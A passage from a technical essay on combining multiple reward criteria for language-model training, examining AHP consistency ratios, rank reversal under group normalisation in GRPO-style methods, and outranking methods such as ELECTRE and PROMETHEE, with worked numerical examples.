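Yang and colleagues note that transitive answers can count as inconsistent, and they treat the consistency ratio (CR) as a relative measure of contradiction. But their procedure accepts revised judgments only if they have a lower CR. A ranking of three criteria with no ties has no contradiction to remove, so the way to lower its CR is to call some of the criteria equally important. They instruct the model not to invent a preference to remove a conflict, but that doesn't prevent it from dropping a correct one.

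Counting the circles makes more sense for answers of this kind. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed this in 1940, and *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends their method to answers that include ties. A clean ranking has no circles, whatever number a program later assigns to "more important". The count is also easy to compare with chance. If ties weren't allowed, a model that answered by flipping coins would avoid circles 75% of the time with three criteria, 12% with five, and about one time in ten million with ten. Finding no circles is therefore weak evidence of a real ordering when the list is short, but very strong evidence when it is long.

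### Can a matrix pass and still misstate the judgments?

With judgments on the full scale, the weights can contradict what the person said even when the CR is low. Bana e Costa and Vansnick, in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, propose a condition of order preservation. If a person says that A exceeds B by more than C exceeds D, then the ratio of A's weight to B's should be larger than the ratio of C's to D's. They give this example with four options, where the last column is a set of weights they found themselves:

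| Comparison | Stated ratio | Ratio of eigenvector weights | Ratio of alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | 9.5 | 13 | 12 |
| B to D | 6.5 | 7 | 8 |
| C to D | 5 | 3.39 | 4 |
| A to C | 4 | 3.83 | 3 |
| B to C | 3 | 2.06 | 2 |
| A to B | 2.5 | 1.86 | 1.5 |

The person judged the ratio of C to D to be larger than the ratio of A to C (5 compared with 4), but the eigenvector weights reverse that order (3.39 compared with 3.83). The alternative weights, 0.48, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.04, keep all six ratios in the order the person gave. The matrix has a CR of 0.05, so standard practice wouldn't require the person to revise the judgments.

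In another of their examples, no weights could keep the order. The judgments include A over C at 5, B over D at 3, C over D at 3 and A over B at 2. The condition then requires

$$\frac{w_A}{w_C} > \frac{w_B}{w_D} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{w_C}{w_D} > \frac{w_A}{w_B}.$$

The product of the left sides and the product of the right sides are both $w_A/w_D$, which can't be greater than itself. The CR is 0.03, lower than in the example where suitable weights exist.

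Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, reply that the condition always holds for consistent judgments but may fail for inconsistent ones, and they object to imposing it. Each direct judgment is only part of the evidence about two options, because indirect comparisons through other options are evidence too. They argue that only the eigenvector reflects all of these indirect comparisons, and that forcing the weights to keep the stated order can make the weights less accurate.

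One of their examples supports them on accuracy. About 30 people agreed on judgments of how much more Americans drink of one beverage than another. The resulting shares were within about one percentage point of the official figures, and the CR was 0.022. This matrix violates the condition too, because the group put coffee at 5 times tea and sodas at 4 times tea, but the weights give 4.2 for coffee and 4.5 for sodas. The order reversed partly because the group had also put sodas, but not coffee, at twice milk. Both ratios are 4.5 in the official figures, so the group's order was wrong, and a method that had to preserve it would have kept the error.

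However, no official figures exist for how much more important safety is than clarity. When the eigenvector contradicts a developer's stated order, it may be correcting a slip or overriding a real preference, and the CR is the same in both cases. The claim that only the eigenvector uses indirect comparisons is also too strong, because the geometric mean method sets the ratio of two weights to the geometric mean of all the comparisons that go through one criterion. Saaty and colleagues also object that the condition changes judgments without asking the decision maker. But Bana e Costa and Vansnick want the analyst to discuss cases where the condition can't be met with the decision maker before proposing any weights, and this seems right whichever method produces the weights.

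A program can find the judgments to discuss by checking which ones might change order when they are converted to weights. *Notes on discrepancy in the pairwise comparisons method* (Kułakowski, 2013) shows that if no ratio of weights differs from its judgment by more than a factor $d$, two judgments keep their order whenever one is more than $d^2$ times the other. In the table above, $d$ is about 1.47, so $d^2$ is about 2.2. The judgments of 9.5 and 4 are therefore certain to keep their order, but those of 5 and 4 might not.

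Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, think the problem Bana e Costa and Vansnick describe comes from contradictory judgments and not from the eigenvector. They give a matrix of five options with a CR of 0.07, in which a person judges *b* to be twice as good as *a*, but *a* gets the higher weight, 0.341 to 0.313. The person also judged *b* equal to *e*, which implies that *a* is half as good as *e*, but then judged *a* to be 4 times as good as *e*. These answers differ by a factor of eight. Weights calculated with the geometric mean also put *a* first, which supports their view. The CR is still low because the CI is an average, and one bad contradiction has little effect among ten pairs.

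Other indices avoid the averaging. *On Inconsistency Indices and Inconsistency Axioms in Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) describes Koczkodaj's index, which measures the worst contradiction in the matrix. It divides the smaller of the direct and indirect comparisons by the larger and subtracts the result from 1. For a, b and e this gives 0.875, far above the limit of 1/3 that *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2015) attributes to Koczkodaj. The index also identifies the three judgments involved, so the developer knows which ones to reread.

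### What revision added

Yang and colleagues tested whether acting on a high CR improves the weights. When the model reconsiders a matrix that exceeds the limit, it sees all its earlier judgments and the reasons for them. The team also tried asking about all the pairs in a single query, while keeping the check and the revision. The table gives the percentage of response pairs that each version ordered correctly:

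| Benchmark | Single query, with revision | Separate queries, no revision | Separate queries, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 78.2 | 79.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 59.2 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 75.8 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.7 | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.3 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 75.5 | 75.2 | 76.2 |

Revision helped most on the hard chat questions, where accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.8%. Without revision, pairwise weights did no better on these questions than equal weights, which scored 80.5%. Revision made no difference on JudgeBench.

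The gain may have little to do with consistency. Revision lets the model reconsider every pair with much more context, which might help even when its first answers were consistent. Accuracy generally rose as the team lowered the limit and so revised more matrices, which fits this explanation as well as theirs. Revising a random selection of matrices would have distinguished between the two explanations. Tuning the limit for each benchmark also biased the comparison somewhat in favour of revision, because the tuning could select a limit high enough to prevent any revision.

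Using separate queries mattered more than checking the judgments afterwards. Single-query judgments went through the same check and revision, but on average they beat equal weights by only 0.9 points, compared with 1.9 for separate queries without any revision. On JudgeBench, the single-query judgments did slightly worse than equal weights.

### Automatic repair

A program can change the judgments until they pass, instead of asking for them again. *CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a system that helps people choose products from reviews, used GPT-5.2 to produce 117 matrices for 20 decisions in areas such as travel, health and finance. Only 67 (57%) had a CR of 0.10 or less, and the highest CR was 0.404. After automatic repair, all 117 passed, and the mean CR fell from 0.105 to 0.007.

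This shows that the repair program works, but Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the repaired weights were any better. The program takes target weights, computes the judgments that would produce them, and rounds these to Saaty's scale. This is useful for someone who has set the weights by hand and wants a matching matrix, but the low CR is a result of the calculation and is not evidence about the model's original judgments.

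He and colleagues repair the judgments of their AHP judge with a different rule and a looser CR limit of 0.15. Their program replaces any entry that is far from the product of two others with that product, kept within the range of the scale. If the matrix still fails, the model judges again. The example with accuracy, clarity and brevity has a CR of 0.14, so it would pass without repair. When a matrix of three criteria fails, every entry is equally far from its product, so the distances don't show which one to replace.

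Their combined system then treats a low CR as a sign of reliability. It gives the AHP score a share of $e^{-7\,\mathrm{CR}}$ and the direct score the rest. If a repair lowers the CR from 0.20 to 0.02, the AHP score's share rises from 25% to 87%, although the model has produced no new judgments. He and colleagues didn't test the system without the repair step, so their results don't show whether the repair helps.

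People seem to dislike having their judgments repaired. Ishizaka and Siraj cite two experiments in which participants preferred the weights from their own inconsistent matrices to the weights from artificially corrected ones. They instead warn people when a new judgment conflicts with earlier ones. A repair program can also suggest changes. *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold* (Bozóki, 2013) shows how to find the smallest number of entries that would have to change. If several repairs are possible, as in the accuracy example, the developer still has to choose one.

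### Consistent and wrong

Suppose a judge model gives friendly closings four times too much weight in every comparison that includes them. Each of its judgments is still a ratio of two weights from one fixed set, so the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C always equals the ratio of A to C, and the CR is zero. A careful judge who makes a few random slips gets a higher CR and may fail the check.

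Yang and colleagues' coding has a similar weakness. It counts a pair as tied when the two display orders give different winners, so a model that always chose the first item would produce a matrix of ones, which has a CR of zero. The resulting equal weights are a reasonable fallback, but the model would get a perfect CR without comparing the criteria at all.

Matrices calculated from data pass for another reason. In Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*, nobody judges importance. The method splits texts into two groups, for instance product reviews with many and with few helpful votes, and measures how differently each criterion's scores are distributed in the two groups. The measure $d_i$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones. If $d_i$ is at least as large as $d_j$,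 the matrix entry is

$$a_{ij} = 1 + 8\,(d_i - d_j).$$

Bang and colleagues drew 300 samples of reviews, and the CR never exceeded 0.039. They take this as evidence that the method has no serious consistency problem. But every entry comes from the same short list of numbers, so the entries can't be very inconsistent with each other. With three criteria, the highest CR this formula can produce is about 0.10, even if the numbers in the list are random. If such a matrix failed the check, there would be no judgments to reconsider. *An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties* (2024) notes this difficulty for data-based matrices in general.

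The weights that passed the consistency check included 0.47 for review length, more than for expertise and specificity combined. These weights may be fine for predicting helpful votes, but a policy trained with them as its reward would learn to write long answers.

Han and colleagues measured people's consistency and correctness separately. Ten pairs of law students, trained by a specialist in decision analysis, used AHP to answer legal questions. The team discarded 12 of their 20 sets of annotations for invalid or inconsistent criteria, so passing was hard even with training. On one type of question, the remaining annotations had a CR of 0.069 but matched the benchmark's answers only 60% of the time. Han and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format made these questions harder. Agreement was highest, at 93%, on two types of question for which they report no CR. With so few groups,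 the study is weak evidence about whether consistent people are usually right, but it does show that a passing CR can't replace a comparison with known answers. The equivalent comparison for a set of criterion weights is to use them to score pairs of responses where the better one is already known, including pairs in which the worse response is longer or friendlier.

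## Why can one more response reverse the order of two others?

Weights that do well on such pairs can still rank the same two responses in opposite orders in different groups. This is rank reversal, in which adding or removing one option changes the order of two others. It can happen whenever a method rescales scores according to which options are on the list. Training recipes that normalise each reward within its group rescale scores in this way for every prompt.

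### A copy changes the winner

AHP uses pairwise comparisons for options as well as for criteria. On each criterion it turns the comparisons into scores that add up to 1, and then takes the weighted sum. Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, showed that this can make the result depend on a copy. Their example has three equally weighted criteria, and Ishizaka and Siraj work through it with these scores:

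| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | AHP total | Total after adding a copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The column sums are 11, 11 and 18, so A's total is (1/11 + 9/11 + 8/18)/3 = 0.45 and B's is (9/11 + 1/11 + 9/18)/3 = 0.47. Adding a copy of B raises the sums to 20, 12 and 27. A's total falls to 0.37, while B and its copy get 0.29 each, so A now ranks first.

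B leads A by 8 points on criterion 1, and A leads B by 8 points on criterion 2. With equal divisors these leads cancel, and B wins because it scores one point higher on criterion 3. The copy adds 9 to the first divisor but only 1 to the second. B's lead on criterion 1 therefore shrinks from 0.73 to 0.40, while A's lead on criterion 2 shrinks only from 0.73 to 0.67. The weights are still equal, but a point on criterion 1 now adds 60% as much to the score as a point on criterion 2.

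A new option can change the ranking without being a copy of an existing one. *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* (Schoner, 1991) gives an example with two equally weighted criteria, where A scores 1 and 3, B scores 3 and 1, and the two tie. A third option that scores 2 and 1 is worse than B on the first criterion and equal on the second, so nobody would pick it, but adding it puts A ahead of B by 0.38 to 0.35. According to Schoner, the ratios between the old totals are guaranteed to stay the same only if the new option changes every criterion's divisor by the same factor.

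### The same thing in a training group

MO-GRPO and GDPO divide by each criterion's standard deviation instead of its sum, but the standard deviation depends on the list too. Take the three responses from the first section and add a fourth, d, which is as clear as b but entirely wrong. The last two columns give the sum of the normalised scores:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Without d | With d |
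|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.43 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1.22 | 0.11 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.22 | 1.96 |
| d | 0 | 0.5 | | −1.65 |

Adding d changes the order from c, a, b to c, b, a. Without d, both criteria have a standard deviation of 0.082. Response a leads b by 0.2 on accuracy, or 0.2/0.082 = 2.45 standard deviations, and trails it by 0.1 on clarity, or 1.22 standard deviations. Adding d raises the standard deviation of accuracy to 0.228 and lowers that of clarity to 0.071. The accuracy lead shrinks to 0.88 standard deviations and the clarity deficit grows to 1.41, so b overtakes a. Training on this group would make a less likely and b slightly more likely because the policy also sampled d, which is false.

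This reversal is derived from the formula, not observed in a training run. Standardising the scores in Belton and Gear's example also puts B first without the copy and A first with it, by a margin of 0.01.

Some pairs are safe. If one response dominates another, no change of divisors can reverse them. Reversal needs a trade-off, and then it depends on how far the extra responses stretch one criterion relative to the other. Suppose that a share $p$ of the group lies $k$ standard deviations from the rest on accuracy and is average on clarity. These responses multiply the ratio of the two standard deviations by

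$$\sqrt{1 + p\,k^2}$$

In the example, $p$ is 1/4 and $k$ is 6.1, which gives 3.2. Response a's lead on accuracy is only twice its deficit on clarity, less than 3.2 times, so the order reverses. Any fourth response with a clarity of 0.5 and an accuracy below about 0.22 would also have reversed it.

Ichihara and colleagues prove that a change of units doesn't affect MO-GRPO's ranking. Their proof doesn't cover the addition of a new response, which changes the divisors and so rescales the normalised scores, just as a change of units rescales the raw ones.

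### Scales that don't depend on the group

Adding the raw scores first avoids the reversal. The totals are 1.0 for a, 0.9 for b and 1.1 for c whether or not d is present, and GRPO then subtracts the same mean from each and divides by the same number. However, the criterion with the widest range dominates the total, as readability did in the translation experiment.

The size and even the sign of the advantages can also change when the order stays the same. In the plain GRPO version of the example, adding d changes b's advantage from −1.22 to +0.11. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) describes a more troubling case, in which the reward is about 1 for agreeing with the group's majority answer and −1 for disagreeing, plus an auxiliary score between −0.05 and 0.05. The auxiliary score can never rank a dissenting response above an agreeing one. But when every response in a group agrees,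 only the auxiliary score varies, and dividing by the standard deviation turns differences of a few hundredths into full-sized advantages. The majority answer may also be wrong. Leaving out the division would keep these differences small, and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving it out improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy.

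Fixed reference points solve both problems. If the developer divides each score by a constant chosen in advance, no criterion dominates because of its units, and no response can affect the order of two others. The constants can come from the ends of the scales used in swing weighting, or from an older dataset, as in one of Ichihara and colleagues' experiments. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) normalises each response's reward against the mean and standard deviation of past rewards for users with similar preferences. These reference points do move, though slowly. The method has a single reward, but the same normalisation would work for each criterion.

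Normalising over the whole batch of prompts has the same effect, but a weaker one. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, contrasts it with normalising by group. By the formula above, a response five standard deviations from the rest changes the exchange rate between two criteria by 60% in a group of 16 but by only 2% in a batch of 512.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a partly fixed scale for training models on images and text. Some of their scores were too close together to be useful. Under one text-matching measure, responses with one mistake and with ten could both score above 0.9. They therefore stretch each criterion's scores within the group, within limits that depend on a fixed threshold. If every response is below the threshold, the scores run from 0 to 0.5, and if every response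 is above it, from 0.5 to 1. Only a group with responses on both sides uses the full range. This prevents the best of several failures from getting full marks, but it doesn't prevent reversal. With a threshold of 0.5, the running example still changes from c, a, b to c, b, a.

### Is a reversal ever right?

Critics of AHP appeal to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the order of two options should not depend on whether a third is available. Saaty and colleagues reply that people reasonably violate it. In their best-known example, a woman in a small town's only hat shop slightly prefers hat a to hat b. The clerk then finds another hat identical to a, and she buys b because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. Saaty and colleagues also object to accounting for this by adding a criterion for the number of copies, because an option's score on it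 would depend on which other options exist.

Schoner accepts some reversals and proposes testing whether they would last if the extra option were removed. For example, a diner distrusts an unfamiliar restaurant and orders steak, which is harder to ruin than salmon. When the waiter mentions frogs' legs, the diner concludes that the chef must be good and switches to salmon. The switch is justified because the new option brought information, and the diner would stay with the salmon even if the frogs' legs ran out. A reversal in AHP disappears when the extra option is removed. Schoner imagines someone who prefers tennis to golf and then discovers hiking, which scores the same as tennis on every criterion. AHP may now rank golf first, although the person would rather play tennis or hike.

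Schoner has the better argument, at least for reward scores. A user normally sees one response, so whether a or b would serve that user better doesn't depend on whether the policy also wrote d. The hat buyer cares about uniqueness, but AHP penalises copies even when nobody does. Schoner would make scarcity a criterion if it matters, and a developer who wants varied responses can likewise score variety.

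A reversal like the diner's can also occur in training. A new response that handles a case all the others missed may show that the others are less complete than they seemed. The judge should then lower the others' scores and keep them lower in later groups. Changing the divisors for one group does not lower the judge's scores for those responses, either in that group or in later ones.

### Dividing by the best option

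Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the best score on that criterion. AHP's supporters later adopted this method, calling it the ideal mode and the original method the distributive mode. In the ideal mode, B beats A by 0.70 to 0.67, and adding a copy of B doesn't change these scores because the best score on each criterion stays the same. But a new option that is best on some criterion can still reverse the order. If it scores 12, 1 and 1, A moves ahead of B by 0.66 to 0.62, although the new option gets only 0.41.

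Ishizaka and Siraj report that Saaty and Vargas published a counterexample of this kind in 1984, and that Belton and Gear replied that the weights should change when the list of options changes. Saaty and colleagues describe another solution: take the best scores from the first set of options and let later options score above 1, which amounts to using a fixed reference point.

The usual advice, as Ishizaka and Siraj summarise it, is to use the distributive mode if the list of options is closed or if options may affect each other's value, and the ideal mode otherwise. Training keeps adding responses, which suggests using the ideal mode. This mode divides each score by the best one. It works well for pass-or-fail rubric items, because the best score is 1 whenever any response passes, so the division changes nothing. It makes no sense for Bradley-Terry scores, because their zero point is arbitrary,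 which makes their ratios arbitrary too.

TOPSIS, a popular method that Hwang and Yoon introduced in 1981, takes both the best and the worst scores from the list. Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, set out the steps:

1. Divide each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its column, and multiply by the criterion's weight.
2. Form an ideal point from the best value in each column and an anti-ideal point from the worst.
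3. Measure each option's straight-line distance to both points.
4. Score each option as its distance from the anti-ideal divided by the sum of the two distances.

They warn that a single extreme option can move these points and reverse the ranking of the others. With equal weights, TOPSIS gives c 0.69, a 0.50 and b 0.31 in the original group of three. Adding an unreadable response that is as accurate as b, with scores of 0.4 for accuracy and 0 for clarity, moves the anti-ideal point to a clarity of 0. Then b, which is clearer than a, overtakes it by 0.71 to 0.69. When scores are normalised by the standard deviation, the same addition reverses a different pair. It makes clarity count for less, so a, which is more accurate than c, overtakes it by 1.62 to 1.29.

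### Criteria on which everything ties

Removing a criterion can also reverse a ranking, even if every option scores the same on it. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (Wedley and Wijnmalen, 2004) analyses an example by Finan and Hurley with two main criteria, weighted 0.55 and 0.45, that each have sub-criteria. Two options tie on a sub-criterion that carries 60% of the first main criterion's weight. The second option wins by 0.523 to 0.477 when this sub-criterion is included, but removing it makes the first option win by 0.51 to 0.49.

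The reversal happens because the removed sub-criterion's weight goes to the remaining sub-criteria under the first main criterion. They had 40% of that criterion's weight and now have all of it, so differences on them count two and a half times as much as before, while differences under the second main criterion count the same. Wedley and Wijnmalen prove that this can't happen when all the criteria are on one level, because removing one then scales up all the other weights by the same factor. Saaty and colleagues blame the recalculation of the weights, and recommend keeping the criterion and giving every option a zero on it.

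Nested rewards have this structure. Suppose a developer averages rubric items into one score, adds a reward for format, and then deletes an item that every response already meets. Each remaining item then counts for more relative to format, which can change the order of the responses. If the rubric is the whole reward, the deletion doesn't change the order.

An exact tie within a group is also harmless under separate normalisation. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that a small constant in the divisor handles a reward that barely varies, such as a format reward that every response earns. A near-tie is a problem if the constant is smaller than the remaining variation. In an earlier example, normalising put response b ahead of the much more accurate a because b was more polite by 0.02. Adding a rude and inaccurate response that scores 0.2 on both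 criteria would widen the spread of politeness and put a back in first place by 2.17 to 1.13. This reversal corrects a mistake, but a reversal in itself shows only that the two groups used different exchange rates, and either could be the better one.

### How often does it happen?

In *Rank Reversal in AHP with consistent judgements*, Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella simulated AHP by generating random scores from 1 to 9 for four options on five criteria, removing one option, and checking whether the other three changed order. Over 100,000 trials, the order changed about 23% of the time when the criteria had equal weights, and less often as more of the weight was concentrated on a few criteria. Pooling the judgments of five people roughly halved the rate. Multiplying the scores, with the weights as exponents, eliminated reversals, because changing a divisor then multiplies every option's total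 by the same factor.

Real options are rarely random, so the 23% is best read as a sign that reversal isn't very unusual. Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, rejects examples like Belton and Gear's, arguing that AHP's priorities are only estimates. That is a fair reason to give little weight to a lead of 0.47 to 0.45. But Fedrizzi and colleagues still found reversals when they used perfectly consistent judgments, so those reversals come from the arithmetic.

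Nobody seems to have published the equivalent measurement for reward scores. In the closest experiment, Fan and colleagues equalised the criteria's gains within each group, but they counted wrong rankings, not reversals caused by an added response. As a rough estimate, if two criteria are uncorrelated and normally distributed, one response five standard deviations from the rest on one criterion reverses about 7% of the other pairs in a group of 16, and under 3% in a group of 64. A response one standard deviation away reverses about 0.5% in a group of 16.

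A judge that sees several responses at once can introduce reversals before any scores are combined. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a test for this in which a judge compares A and B alongside C and then alongside D. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a related experiment on Jev, a model that chooses among listed options. On a set of banking queries, adding one option changed the top choice for 5 to 6% of items, and adding a near-copy of an existing option changed it for 15%. On contested items, the rates were 14 to 16% and 31%. Some of the changes with a near-copy may be switches to the copy. A judge that scores each response separately avoids this problem.

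The order of two weights can also reverse when the list stays the same. In *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, Mazurek and Calvo (2025) used astronauts' comparisons of features for a planned NASA space station. The astronauts said only which feature was more important, and NASA coded each answer as 2. When Mazurek and Calvo raised the code to 4 or more, two of the six features swapped places under the eigenvector method. Under the geometric mean, the two features tied whatever the code, and Mazurek and Calvo prove that changing the code can never make features swap places under this method.

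Yang and colleagues' ratio $\alpha$ for rubric items is the same kind of code, so their choice of $\alpha$ could affect which item gets more weight when the answers contradict each other. The astronauts' answers contained some contradictions, with a consistency ratio of 0.08 when the code was 2. With a code of 4, the consistency ratio is at least 0.3, so the answers would have failed the usual check before the swap.

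### When does it harm training?

An occasional reversal probably does little damage. Each update sums the advantages from many groups, so if a beats b in most of them, a few reversed groups only make the update favour a less strongly. A single odd response also has less effect in a larger group.

Larger groups don't reduce the effect of a kind of response that the policy produces regularly, because the distortion in the formula depends on the share $p$, which stays the same as groups grow. With the spreads of the running example, a falls behind b whenever more than 8% of the responses are like d. A policy that is badly wrong a tenth of the time would therefore learn, in nearly every large group, to favor b's clarity over a's accuracy. Accuracy would count for less among the acceptable responses because the policy still makes serious errors. Since d gets a strongly negative advantage, the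 effect should fade as training removes those errors, but by then the policy will have had many updates in the wrong direction.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, reports that none of the four GDPO variants it tried beat its baseline. It blames separate normalisation for diluting the signal from correctness, and advises letting other rewards count only once an answer is correct. This may be related to reversals, but the evidence is weak because one run crashed or was unstable, another ran out of memory, and dilution can occur without any reversals.

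A developer can measure how often this happens with scores that training has already produced. For each group, a program leaves out one response at a time, normalises the scores again, and counts how many of the remaining pairs change order. If most of these changes go against the same criterion, fixed divisors are the safer choice.

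## What would outranking do with reward scores?

Fixed divisors keep one response from reversing the order of two others. With a weighted sum, though, the developer still has to set an exchange rate between every pair of scores, and a dangerous answer can still win if it is accurate and clear enough. Outranking methods, which Bernard Roy introduced in France in the mid-1960s, do not add up the scores. In Roy's approach, one option outranks another if the criteria on which it is at least as good carry enough total weight and it is not too much worse on any single criterion.

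### A majority and a veto

Roy's methods form the ELECTRE family. *Differentially Private Rankings via Outranking Methods and Performance Data Aggregation* (Del Vasto-Terrientes, 2025) briefly describes one of them, ELECTRE III, which gives each criterion a weight and three thresholds. A gap below the indifference threshold $q$ counts as a tie, and a gap above the preference threshold $p$ counts as a clear difference. A deficit above the veto threshold $v$ blocks the outranking, however good the other scores are.

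To test whether response e outranks response f, take the number of points by which e trails f on each criterion. The criterion gives full support if this deficit is at most $q$ (or if e is ahead), no support if it is above $p$, and partial support in between. Its discordance, the strength of its objection, is 0 up to $p$ and rises in a straight line to 1 at $v$. The concordance $C$ is the weighted sum of the supports, with weights that add up to 1. The credibility of the outranking is then

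$$\rho(e,f) = C(e,f) \prod_{j:\, D_j > C} \frac{1 - D_j(e,f)}{1 - C(e,f)}$$

where $D_j$ is the discordance of criterion $j$. Only objections stronger than the concordance reduce the credibility. Response e outranks f if the credibility reaches a cutting level, usually between 0.5 and 1.

Suppose three criteria have equal weights and scores from 0 to 100, the cutting level is 0.6, and the thresholds are 3, 10 and 25. Del Vasto-Terrientes uses these threshold values, among others, for ratings on this scale.

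| Criterion | e | f | Support for e over f | Discordance | Support for f over e | Discordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90 | 70 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Clarity | 85 | 70 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Safety | 60 | 90 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The plain sum puts response e ahead of f by 235 to 230, and e scores higher on two of the three criteria, which gives it a concordance of 0.67. But e scores 30 points lower on safety, which is beyond the veto threshold, so its credibility is 0 and it doesn't outrank f. Response f doesn't outrank e either, since its concordance is only 0.33 and discordance on accuracy lowers its credibility to 0.17. In ELECTRE, such a pair is incomparable.

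The veto takes effect gradually. If e trailed f by 20 points on safety, the claim that e outranks f would still have a credibility of 0.67, which is high enough for the claim to hold. The credibility would fall to 0.40 at 22 points and to 0 at 25.

### Weights as votes

A weight in ELECTRE works like a number of votes. Response e's 20-point lead on accuracy gives it a third of the votes, and a 50-point lead would give it the same third. Asking how important a criterion is therefore makes more sense here than for a weighted sum, where the question is meaningless unless somebody states the ranges. The scores also don't need a common unit. If a developer reports safety from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100 and divides the safety thresholds by 100 too, the results don't change.

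Outranking suits Bradley-Terry reward models, whose units depend on how easily raters notice a difference. In the earlier example, a sum counted an improvement in clarity four times as much as an equally valuable improvement in accuracy. In a vote, each improvement counts once if both gaps exceed their thresholds.

A developer could use the Bradley-Terry formula to set two of the thresholds. The indifference threshold could be a gap of 0.4, which means that 60% of raters would pick the higher-scoring response, and the preference threshold could be a gap of 1.1, which means that 75% would. Figueira, Greco and Roy (2019) explain in *ELECTRE-Score* that these thresholds mainly represent imperfect knowledge of the data, not preferences, so agreement among raters is a reasonable basis for them.

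The size of a score gap is a poor basis for the veto threshold, which should depend on how serious a deficit is. In the earlier example, a misspelled name produced a gap of 2.9 and a wrong drug dose a gap of only 0.8, so a veto threshold of 2 would reject the response with the misspelling but not the one with the wrong dose.

Da Silva Vieira and colleagues cite Peter Fishburn's strict definition of non-compensation, under which the preference between two options depends only on which criteria favour each, not on the sizes of the differences. They count pairwise methods as meeting it. A simple vote does, but methods with thresholds or vetoes also depend on the sizes of the differences. That dependence seems right for rewards, since a simple vote would treat a trivial safety lead and an enormous one alike.

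### Incomparable pairs, cycles and Arrow's theorem

Outranking avoids exchange rates, but its comparisons may not produce a ranking. Figueira and colleagues, who include Roy, acknowledge that cycles may be quite frequent and that the result may depend on irrelevant options. They also say that value functions do better if the scores are numerical and precise and the decision maker accepts compensation throughout.

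A cycle needs only three responses and three equally weighted criteria. Suppose the scores for accuracy, clarity and safety are (90, 50, 70) for the first response, (70, 90, 50) for the second and (50, 70, 90) for the third. Without vetoes, the first beats the second by scoring higher on accuracy and safety, the second beats the third on accuracy and clarity, and the third beats the first on clarity and safety. If three criteria rank the responses independently and at random, any three responses have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. A group of 16 responses contains 560 sets of three, so it would have about 31 cycles on average. Real criteria usually agree more than random rankings do, which makes cycles rarer.

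ELECTRE also has more parameters to set. With three criteria, it needs three weights, nine thresholds and a cutting level, while a weighted sum needs only the three weights.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that problems of this kind are unavoidable. His theorem concerns rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into one complete ranking without cycles, whatever the voters' rankings are. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

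- If every voter puts one option above another, so does the rule.
- The order of two options depends only on how the voters order those two.
- No voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

The proof doesn't require the voters to be people, so it also applies to criteria that each rank the responses. A rule that uses only these rankings must give up at least one of the proof's conditions. A majority vote, the simplest form of outranking, gives up the guarantee of a ranking without cycles. Putting safety first, and using the other criteria only to break ties, makes safety a dictator. That may be acceptable, as nobody's rights are at stake when a criterion loses, but exact ties are so rare with continuous scores that the other criteria would almost never affect the result.

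A weighted sum of raw scores never produces a cycle, and no third response can change the order of two others. But the weighted sum breaks the second condition, because the order of two responses depends on how large their differences are, not only on which response each criterion favours. Comparing the sizes of differences on separate criteria requires exchange rates. A developer who doesn't trust the exchange rates has to give up something else, such as a ranking without cycles.

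### From comparisons to a number

GRPO needs one reward per response, and a list of outranking pairs doesn't provide it. PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, does. For each criterion, a preference function $P_j(a,b)$ states how strongly a is preferred to b, from 0 to 1. The weighted average over the criteria is $\Pi(a,b)$. In PROMETHEE II, an option's score is its net flow, the average amount by which it beats the other options minus the average amount by which they beat it:

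$$\phi(a) = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{x \neq a} \big[\Pi(a,x) - \Pi(x,a)\big]$$

The simplest preference function is 1 for any lead and 0 otherwise. With this function and equal weights, the running example gives:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Net flow | Net flow with three copies of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| d | 0 | 0.5 | | −0.3 |

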